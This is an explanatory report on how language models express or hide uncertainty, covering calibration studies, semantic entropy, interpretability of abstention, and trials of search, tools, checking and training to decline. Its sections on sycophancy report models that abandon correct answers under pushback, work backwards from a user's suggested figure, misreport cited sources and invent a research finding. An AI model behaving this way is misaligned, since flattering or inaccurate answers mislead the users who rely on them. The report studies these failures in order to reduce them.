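Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can see how close it came to writing something else. In the invented example about Tokyo and Sydney, the model gave "800" a probability of 85% after "about 7,". If it had given "800" 30%, "300" 28% and "900" 25%, its answer would have read just as smoothly, but a reader who saw the probabilities would know that the model was close to guessing.

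The probabilities a model assigns apply to wordings, not facts. Suppose a model gives "7,800 km" a probability of 30%, "about 7,800 kilometres" 25% and "4,850 miles" 25%. No single wording looks likely, but together they add up to 80% for what is in effect one answer.

Post-training can also make the probabilities less reliable. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely after pretraining but much less well after post-training. Training a model to produce the responses that raters prefer doesn't specifically reward keeping its probabilities in line with its accuracy.

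A model's token probabilities can still be more useful than the confidence it states. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion weights usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, but the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities for their leading models, though.

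### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

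H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model gives these five answers for the distance between Tokyo and Sydney:

- 7,800 km
- about 4,850 miles
- roughly 7,830 km
- 7,300 km
- just over 7,800 kilometres

Four of the five answers agree to within half a percent, since 4,850 miles is 7,805 km. The two groups contain 80% and 20% of the answers, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72. It would be zero if all five answers agreed and 2.32 if no two did. Comparing wordings instead of meanings would give five different answers and an entropy of 2.32, making a fairly settled answer look like a blind guess.

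When the answers are numbers, someone also has to decide how close two of them must be to count as the same. If the tolerance were 10%, the 7,300 km answer would count as the same as the others and the entropy would fall to zero.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for doctors, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures of confidence, for both short questions and long answers. The method doesn't require retraining the model, but the model has to answer each question several times.

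Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to the drone question every time, so its entropy there was zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash's wrong positions for St Anne's Column also mostly agreed. Stock-answer errors and falsehoods learned from the training text are likely to be consistent too.

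### Confidence stated in words

In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, Freiberger (2025) asked ChatGPT to name two capital cities and say how certain it was of each. It said it was "completely certain" about Paris but only 99% sure of Malabo, because Equatorial Guinea was moving its capital to Ciudad de la Paz. When Freiberger asked where the 99% came from, ChatGPT described it as a qualitative estimate, not a reading of its internal probabilities.

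As Şenol and colleagues recount, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can learn to predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly. The models' evaluations of their own answers also correlated moderately with how accurate those answers were.

Later measurements show that models are too confident on average, and that the error varies with the difficulty of the question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions.

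People show the same pattern, and it can arise just because confidence varies less than accuracy does. If a model gives 85% confidence for both the distance from Vienna to Salzburg and the distance between two Iranian villages, that figure is probably too low for the first and far too high for the second.

One of the six tests resembles a distance question, because the model has to estimate a number and judge how close it is. The model was given a person's sex and minimum age, and had to estimate the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, but the probability based on life tables was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, models trained for reasoning were well calibrated, with average confidence of 53.5% and accuracy of 54.2%. The other models were overconfident, with average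 confidence of 66.5% and accuracy of 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)². Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

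Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, though that alone doesn't prove they were badly calibrated. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model cannot average more than 0.25.

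More reasoning helped GPT-5 a little. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

The 14-model study that Şenol and colleagues ran in August 2026 used much harder questions, mostly meant to be beyond the models' knowledge. For the answers that a model gave without hedging, they measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Four of the models show how differently caution and calibration can combine:

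| Model | Declined or hedged | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 14 points |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 42 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 37 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 74 points |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged more often than any other model, but its confidence in its remaining answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. GPT-5.4-mini answered most questions outright and had the second-smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the 14 models. These gaps would be smaller on ordinary questions. Any answer about an invented place is wrong, for example, so a model that is 80% sure of its answer has a gap of 80 points.

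Stated confidence can be hard to interpret. The researchers told the models to state zero confidence when they gave no answer, but the typical model did so after only about a third of its refusals. Some stated 95% or more, perhaps as a measure of confidence in the decision to decline.

Stated confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports that ChatGPT-5 scored 78.8% after a correction for guessing, but that its confidence had no significant relationship with its accuracy.

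A recent model did better at predicting its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give each a probability. They then asked it to resolve the 87 that remained after an audit. When a problem it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled problem had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random forecasts. The model had already excluded problems it thought it was unlikely to settle, which probably made the rest harder to rank.

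A single percentage also leaves out the alternative answers. Freiberger describes research by Sinead Williamson of Apple and colleagues, who tested whether 20 models could summarise the range of answers they might give. The models' summaries tended to mention "arbitrary possibilities, not those that the LLM actually believes in." A model that answered 7,800 km on some attempts and 7,300 km on others might therefore give the distance as "7,800 or possibly 8,200 km".

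### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Some models' activations predict their accuracy better than their stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with seven or eight billion weights in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They measured how often a model got each question right over 50 attempts, then fitted a linear formula to predict that rate from the model's activations, much as Gurnee and Tegmark had done for latitude and longitude. For one Qwen model, the formula accounted for 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions.

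A separate formula predicted the confidence the model stated, and the two formulas relied on almost unrelated combinations of activations. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express it. The formulas alone don't quite prove this, because different combinations of activations can make similar predictions. But the result fits the poor match between these models' stated confidence and their accuracy.

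In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the moment when a model starts to answer or decline. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, both answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its most likely openings for an answer, such as "According to", and for a refusal, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the more likely of these two openings correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline.

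The preference for answering was usually weaker on unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that something was missing. They still preferred to answer 27% of those questions on average, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

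A small program trained to read these parts chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models themselves did. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers did not reflect. But many of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a document needed to answer them. Detecting that a document is missing may be easier than detecting that the model can't recall where a village is.

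### When a name looks familiar

Anthropic found that a familiar name can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default tendency to decline to answer, which is one way a model's doubt could be left out of its answer. The full paper, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, includes a case where this seems to have caused an error without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about the less well-known Josh Batson, it said it could not confidently name one.

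Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the features that signal a known answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. The model had apparently treated recognising the name as knowing the answer.

The evidence comes from a few examples in one small model, and the researchers acknowledge it is incomplete. They had to change the features far beyond their usual levels to get interesting effects. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

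*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested similar features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Google's small Gemma 2 model. These features distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, songs and cities. When Che and Li boosted the unknown-name feature as strongly as the original study had, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. But setting the feature to a high value within its normal range raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

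They then copied the feature's normal value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in how often the model declined to answer, and even that could be chance. In Meta's Llama 3.1, copying a broader pattern of activations reproduced 89% of the difference. But removing the pattern eliminated only 7%, so other parts of the model may carry the same information.

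Another experiment compared common names with rare aliases, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Gemma was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. Copying all of the model's activations at the end of the name recovered nearly all of the improvement, but copying the known-name feature alone recovered none.

A model can detect an invented name and still make up an answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a signal that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but pushed the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was about 99% likely to begin its answer with the first part of the country's name.

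The later work supports the general idea that models register how familiar a name is and that this affects their answers. It casts doubt on the simpler version, in which a single feature switches the model between answering and declining. None of these tests repeated the experiment on Claude, so Anthropic's explanation may still be right for that model.

### What reaches the reader

A reader sees one sampled answer, without its probability or the other answers the model might have given. If the answer contains no expression of doubt, the reader has to judge it from its wording and what they already know.

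People can usually recognise hedging when they look for it. Şenol and colleagues had two people independently sort 560 responses into refusals, hedged answers, plain correct answers and plain wrong ones, and the two disagreed on only 25. The study's automatic classifier matched the human labels much less closely. It often treated cautious responses as plain statements, so it understated how often the models declined or hedged by about 14 percentage points in this sample. But the two people were following written definitions, and a hurried reader may miss a "probably" that they noticed.

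A reader's own sense of doubt is also an unreliable check. In one of the trivia tests in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people's confidence in an answer was almost unrelated to whether it was right. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet were better at judging their own answers, though not especially good. The people were also judging their own answers, not a chatbot's, but someone who can't tell which of their own trivia answers are wrong will probably struggle to spot a chatbot's wrong answers to the same questions.

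A convincing explanation can hide an error as well. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared responses that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written responses that confirmed it. People tended to prefer the truthful response, but sometimes chose the false one. These preferences affect other conversations too, because developers use people's ratings in post-training.

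The researchers also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each response for 23 characteristics, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how each one affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though no single characteristic changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

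### Why "Are you sure?" is a weak test

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek the user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. It makes asking a chatbot whether it is sure, a common way to check an answer, much less useful. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 factual and mathematical questions, then challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. The assistants sometimes changed correct answers even after stating high confidence in them.

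When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. Suppose a model with that habit gets 80 of 100 distance questions right, and the user challenges every answer. It will withdraw about 78 of the right answers and, we can assume, all 20 of the wrong ones. About 20% of the withdrawn answers were wrong, roughly the same share as among all 100, so a retraction gives the user almost no evidence that the original answer was wrong.

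A retraction would be better evidence of an error if the model withdrew fewer correct answers. If it withdrew only eight of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, 64% of the withdrawn answers would have been wrong. Users seldom know how often a model withdraws correct answers. The new answer may also be no better than the old one, as Forth found.

Users can also influence a chatbot's answer by suggesting one. In the same study, when people mentioned a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the least affected of the five models.

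Anthropic's researchers later traced such an effect inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. A chatbot asked to confirm that two towns are 200 km apart could construct its working backwards from that figure in the same way.

All of these measurements come from older models, so the 98% in particular is no guide to current rates. A model can also refuse to back down when its first answer was wrong, as one of the models that Forth challenged did when it defended an arithmetic mistake.

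### Missing knowledge or unexpressed doubt

Many wrong answers occur when a model lacks a fact but answers anyway. On the hard factual questions in AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy. If the two versions contain roughly the same facts, then by a rough estimate a model with the same knowledge could have avoided nearly half of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers while losing very few right ones.

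The remaining wrong answers are harder to classify. Some probably came with a weak sign of doubt, but acting on it would have meant withholding many right answers too, the tradeoff Yona and colleagues describe. Others may have come with no sign of doubt.

A model could probably flag its errors about distances between obscure places. ChatGPT gave very different distances between Kashmar and Kesheh depending on the language and wording of the question, so comparing its answers would have shown that it was guessing. GPT-5.2 was consistently wrong about the drone, so the same comparison would not have revealed the error. Errors like that require better information or an outside check, because asking the model to be more candid about its doubts would not help.

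## Trials of the remedies: search, tools, checking and declining to answer

Developers have four main remedies for wrong answers. They can let a model search the web, give it tools such as a calculator or a map service, check its answers, or train it to decline when it is unsure. In controlled trials each remedy removes many errors, but each depends on steps the model can get wrong.

### Search

After a model writes a search query, it receives a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). It may open some of the pages before it answers.

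*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; results updated August 2026) tested four models on the same 783 questions with search off and with search on. All the answers were old enough for the models to have learned them in training. Search raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 41% to 75% and GPT-5-mini's from 52% to 85%. Haiku chose to search on 681 of the questions. With search, it corrected 295 of its wrong answers, replaced 33 right answers with wrong ones, and was wrong both times on 143 questions.

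The larger models gained less. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%. These gains are less certain, because the paper's breakdown lists 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, while an accuracy of 75.5% would mean only 192.

Search helps less when the answer is long and detailed. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, held conversations with models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. With search, the average rate fell from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. The results on research papers show which errors remained:

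| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the models mostly stopped inventing references, but about half the time GPT-5.2 still misreported what the papers contained. This was partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

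### Where search goes wrong

Sometimes the model doesn't search. Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently runs a company. The models answered between 6% and 12% of these without searching, and all of those answers were wrong.

Other searches return the wrong pages. The best model, GPT-5, got only 71% of the 288 questions right. Kale and a second reader sorted samples of the failed searches by cause. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 44% of the sampled failures came from a badly worded query, 40% from an outdated or otherwise poor source, and 16% from misusing a good source. When Kale ran a Google search for each question and gave GPT-5 a summary of the top two results, GPT-5 got 91% right. The comparison shows that the right answers were easy to find, but not how much the model contributed to the failures, because the two set-ups used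 different search engines.

A model can also have the right page in its results and not read it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026. Luna answered 93.5% of the plain questions correctly, but in more than half of all its searches it relied on snippets and opened no page. In one case, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and said yes, citing PayPal's own website.

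Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six other model set-ups identical search results. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The difference may be partly because some models both open pages less often and are weaker overall. A separate experiment is better evidence that reading the page matters. Gemma 4 31B accepted an athlete's former club as the current one in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 11 errors in 47 to one in 50, but the small Qwen3-8B still made eight errors in 49.

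The researchers examined Qwen3-8B's internal computation to see why having the page was not always enough. In the failed cases, the model had taken in the new information, and the new club ranked above the old one partway through the computation. The old club, which came from the model's memory, then overtook it in the final layers.

### Citations that do not support the answer

A citation lets the reader check an answer, but the source may not support it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected ten search-enabled models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not support the sentence citing it, or the sentence seriously distorted what the page said. In 27.1%, the source was unsuitable, such as a personal blog cited on a medical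 question.

The two faults tended to occur in different models. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source only 8% of the time but misreported its sources 42% of the time. Claude Haiku misreported its sources 12% of the time and chose an unsuitable one 30% of the time. A link to a government website is therefore weak evidence that the sentence next to it is right. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) similarly warns that when agents write long research reports, working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors.

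Walters and colleagues found far fewer bad citations, between 1% and 9% depending on the model. They counted a citation as bad only if the page contradicted one short fact, whereas Seo and colleagues also counted pages that lacked the claim. Seo and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the citations, though it agreed well with human judges on a sample. The lower figures are probably the better guide for a single number such as a distance, and the higher figures for a page of explanation with a link after each sentence.

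Search can also make a model overconfident. In Kale's tests, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 8 to 21 percentage points when it could search, although more of its answers were right.

### Tools

Finding a distance is a nearly ideal task for a tool, because a map database holds the coordinates and a program can calculate the distance from them. On the West Lafayette questions, map tools raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 3.1% to 99.3% at about twice the cost.

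For a road distance, the model looks up each place, passes both results to a routing engine and copies the distance into its answer. Choudhary and colleagues designed their tools to return an error message when a lookup fails, because a tool that guessed the place without flagging it would return a plausible route from the wrong town. Models differed in how well they recovered from failed calls. A model from the company MiniMax averaged 0.60 failed calls per question but still scored 99.7%, while GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.57 and scored only 73.6%.

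The model also has to detect when it needs a tool. The West Lafayette test hardly measured this, because its instructions told the models to use the tools. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it directly on four small open models in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave each model 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator, and counted the calculator as necessary for any problem the model got wrong at least once. When they made a calculator available, Llama 3.2 3B used it on 526 of the 2,085 problems where it needed it. Qwen3-8B used it on 438 of the 578 problems where it needed it, and on another 1,526 where it didn't.

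The four models' tool use did not match their need for it on 27–54% of the arithmetic problems and 31–42% of a set of factual questions. Much of this mismatch is harmless, since an unnecessary calculation takes time but rarely causes an error. The models' activations often indicated a need for help even when the models didn't call a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly found that a model's stated need for help did not consistently predict whether it called a tool.

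Models also call tools that cannot help. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when no available tool was relevant to the question, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models up to 37.5%.

Finding the right place is harder than calculating the distance. In *MESSY STREETS*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026) gave 12 geocoding services 1,000 real addresses as they appeared on websites, including abbreviations, repetitions and errors. A result counted as correct if it fell in the same grid cell (about 1.2 by 0.6 km) as the true location. Google Maps was right for 88% of the addresses and Nominatim, a free service based on OpenStreetMap, for 56%. Some of the misses probably fell just across the edge of a cell, since Google Maps was within about 20 km for almost 99% of the addresses.

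Nominatim mostly erred more safely, by returning nothing instead of a wrong result. This happened for 32% of the addresses, because one unrecognised word, such as the "Ste" in a suite number, can make the whole search fail. The researchers corrected the text of 20 failed addresses, and all 20 then worked. A chatbot could plausibly make such corrections before calling the service, but the study did not test this.

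A calculator helps less in physics because it evaluates whatever formula the model gives it. If a model chose the standard Lorentz formula when the question required the inverse, the calculator would do the arithmetic correctly and the answer would still be wrong.

### Checking the answer

The check that takes the fewest resources is to have the model review its own work, but the model often misses its mistakes, as Zhang's tests with imaginary physical worlds showed. Access to outside information makes the review more useful. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models detect, locate and correct false statements in a text. Web search improved all three, generally by more than letting the model reason at length, though the quality of the pages it found limited the gains.

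A second model is a better check if its errors differ from the first model's. Walters and colleagues measured how much the errors overlap. When Luna had given an outdated answer in its own search, models working from the fixed search results gave an outdated answer to the same question 13% of the time, compared with 5% when Luna had been right. A second model would therefore catch most of Luna's outdated answers, missing about 13 in 100. If its errors were unrelated to Luna's, it would miss about five.

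The overlap is probably worse for mistakes that appear in both models' training data, such as the equal-transit-time explanation of lift. Two models may agree on that explanation only because they were trained on the same textbooks.

The most thorough method takes an answer apart and compares each claim with a source. Fan and colleagues built a checker that does this automatically:

1. It lists the factual claims in the answer, with the source cited for each.
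2. It searches for evidence up to five times per claim, and stops early if it has enough.
3. It opens the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. It judges whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours annotating more than 120 claims about research papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the automatic checker matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. An earlier checker that read only search snippets matched it 81.8% of the time. The search calls for ten long answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model.

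Even with an 88% agreement rate, an answer with eight claims would have about one doubtful verdict. The method also assumes that the source is correct. A checker that opened the flight site's page would find full support for the false claim that Sydney is 24,493 km from Tokyo. The method is little help when an answer is a chain of reasoning about a particular drone or pendulum, because no web page describes that situation.

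### Training a model to decline

The usual way to teach a model to say "I don't know" is to find out which questions it gets wrong and train it to decline those, which requires knowing the right answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (August 2026) tried a method that doesn't need them. They had six small open models answer a set of training questions and recorded the average log-probability that each model gave to the words of its answer. They then trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to keep its own answers to the rest.

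On 700 new questions, the method did about as well as training with known answers, with no detectable difference for any of the six models. Training the models harder on the doubtful questions, without teaching them to decline, didn't help.

The hallucination rates fell a long way, but mostly because the models now answered far fewer questions. The table converts the published rates for four of the models into answers per 100 questions, assuming that the original models answered everything:

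| Model | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 59 | 23 | 5 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 44 | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34 | 66 | 7 | 2 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 58 | 16 | 3 | 81 |

After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave 38 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer right ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points. The model would score 56 − 44k before training and 32 − 6k afterwards, so training raises the score if k is more than 24/38, or about 0.63. A driver who would waste an afternoon on a wrong distance is clearly better off with the trained model, but someone who is idly curious, and for whom a wrong answer does almost no harm, would be better off with the original.

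Asaria and colleagues also report about seven useful refusals for every right answer lost, but at the settings in the table the ratio is between 1.6 and 3.1. The figure of seven presumably comes from a setting at which the models declined less often. The same seems true of their estimate that, on 36% of all the questions, the model gave a wrong answer with too much confidence for the signal to flag it. A stricter setting catches more of these errors but also loses more right answers.

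*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared two other approaches on the open model Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, penalties for wrong ones and zero for declining. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether each answer was good enough to show.

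The selector worked better than a simple filter based on the model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it showed answers to 31% of the questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. On a second set of questions, 43% of the answers the selector showed were wrong, and under the study's scoring it did worse than a model that never answers. A selector trained on trivia may therefore not be safe to use on distances or physics. The reinforcement learning trials varied too much from run to run to show which changes to the training helped.

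The grading may have inflated that error rate. Answers had to match a reference text exactly, and when the researchers reviewed 62 answers marked wrong, they found that 40 were right. Those 62 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a corrected rate.

### Whether reasoning makes models less willing to decline

Reasoning makes many answers more accurate, but it may also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that two models trained for reasoning were 24% worse at abstaining. In another experiment, giving one model more room to reason made it more accurate but less likely to abstain. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when not to answer helped models abstain, both with and without reasoning.

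Two later studies had similar results. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could detect that a question was unanswerable but still answered it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than either those versions or people, and they wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

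The harm does not seem inevitable. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention in the study of seven models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions with a missing premise. The models learned to refuse such questions and became slightly better at hard mathematics. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning on than off, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning on. Abstention probably depends more on what the developer rewarded during training than on reasoning itself.

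Most of these tests use questions that nobody could answer because some information is missing. They are good evidence of how chatbots handle a physics problem that omits the angle of a slope, or a request for the distance to "Springfield" with no state given. They are weaker evidence of how chatbots handle answerable questions when the model can't retrieve the fact, such as the location of a village.

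### Why errors persist although remedies exist

Cost and delay are the easiest reasons not to search to measure, and both are small for a single question. In Kale's tests, a search added about one cent per question. At that price, searching for a million questions would cost $10,000, so a company with a large free service has a reason to ration searches. Companies don't publish how they decide when a model should search, so it is conjecture that they ration searches for this reason.

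The effect of fast default models is better documented. OpenAI has described low reasoning settings as typical of ChatGPT use. When it launched GPT-5, the fast model made major errors more than twice as often as the reasoning model. Many users therefore get less accurate answers than the company's products can give.

A common explanation is that users dislike refusals, but the studies covered here offer little direct evidence for it. Yona and colleagues suspect that developers won't accept losing right answers, and the trials of declining show how large that loss can be. But the experiments on people's preferences measured whether they like agreement and truth, not whether they would rather have a guess than an honest "I don't know".

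Researchers have only partly measured test incentives. Ravikumar, like Kalai and colleagues, counted tests that give no credit for declining to answer, but these counts don't show how much the scoring makes finished chatbots guess.

The lack of an outside check matters most for explanations, because a routing engine can verify a road distance but no comparable service can verify an explanation of lift. This conclusion follows from how the checking methods work, but nobody appears to have measured how many wrong explanations go undetected as a result.

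As errors become rarer, users may also look for them less. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a study of poetry workshops. The summary claimed that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the study. He has since seen almost no invented references in his own use, and he worries that people have stopped checking. This is one user's experience, but it is consistent with search fixing invented references sooner than misreported content.

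### What a user can do about a distance

The most reliable way to get a distance is to use a map or routing service, either directly or through a chatbot that shows it has called one. The question should name the region or country of each place and specify road or straight-line distance. The user should then check on the map that the service found the right two places, because errors are most likely at that step.

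If the chatbot answers from memory, its figure for the distance between two large, distant cities is probably good enough for general interest, but its figure for small towns or addresses isn't. Asking again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer, can expose a guess, since figures that differ widely can't all be right. Matching figures are much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

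The difference in latitude between two places gives a rough lower limit on the distance between them, at about 111 km per degree. Tokyo and Sydney are 69.55 degrees of latitude apart, so the distance between them is at least 7,700 km. A reader can therefore tell that an answer of 7,300 km is wrong without knowing the true distance.

Illingworth asks the chatbot for the original source of every number and the exact sentence that supports it, and estimates that checking a figure takes about two minutes. A model can invent the quotation too, so if it cites a web page, the user should open it.

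### What a user can do about a physics question

For physics, the tests support turning reasoning on, describing any picture in words, and asking the model to state its assumptions. A calculator or short program helps with the arithmetic once the formula is right.

The formula or explanation itself needs a different test, and trying simple numbers often works. GPT-5.2 claimed that nobody could compare the two views of the drone without knowing the speeds. If the drone flies at 3 metres per second and the boat moves at 4, at right angles, Alice sees the drone move at 5, and she still sees 5 if the two speeds are swapped. Both times she sees a higher speed than the other observer does, so the claim looks doubtful.

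A familiar case can also show that an explanation is wrong. If wings needed a longer upper surface to produce lift, a paper aeroplane with flat wings could not glide. When the answer matters, the user should then compare the explanation with a textbook or a university page that discusses the specific point in doubt, and not only with a second chatbot. These checks are based on the kinds of error the tests found, but no trial here has measured how many wrong answers ordinary users would catch with them.
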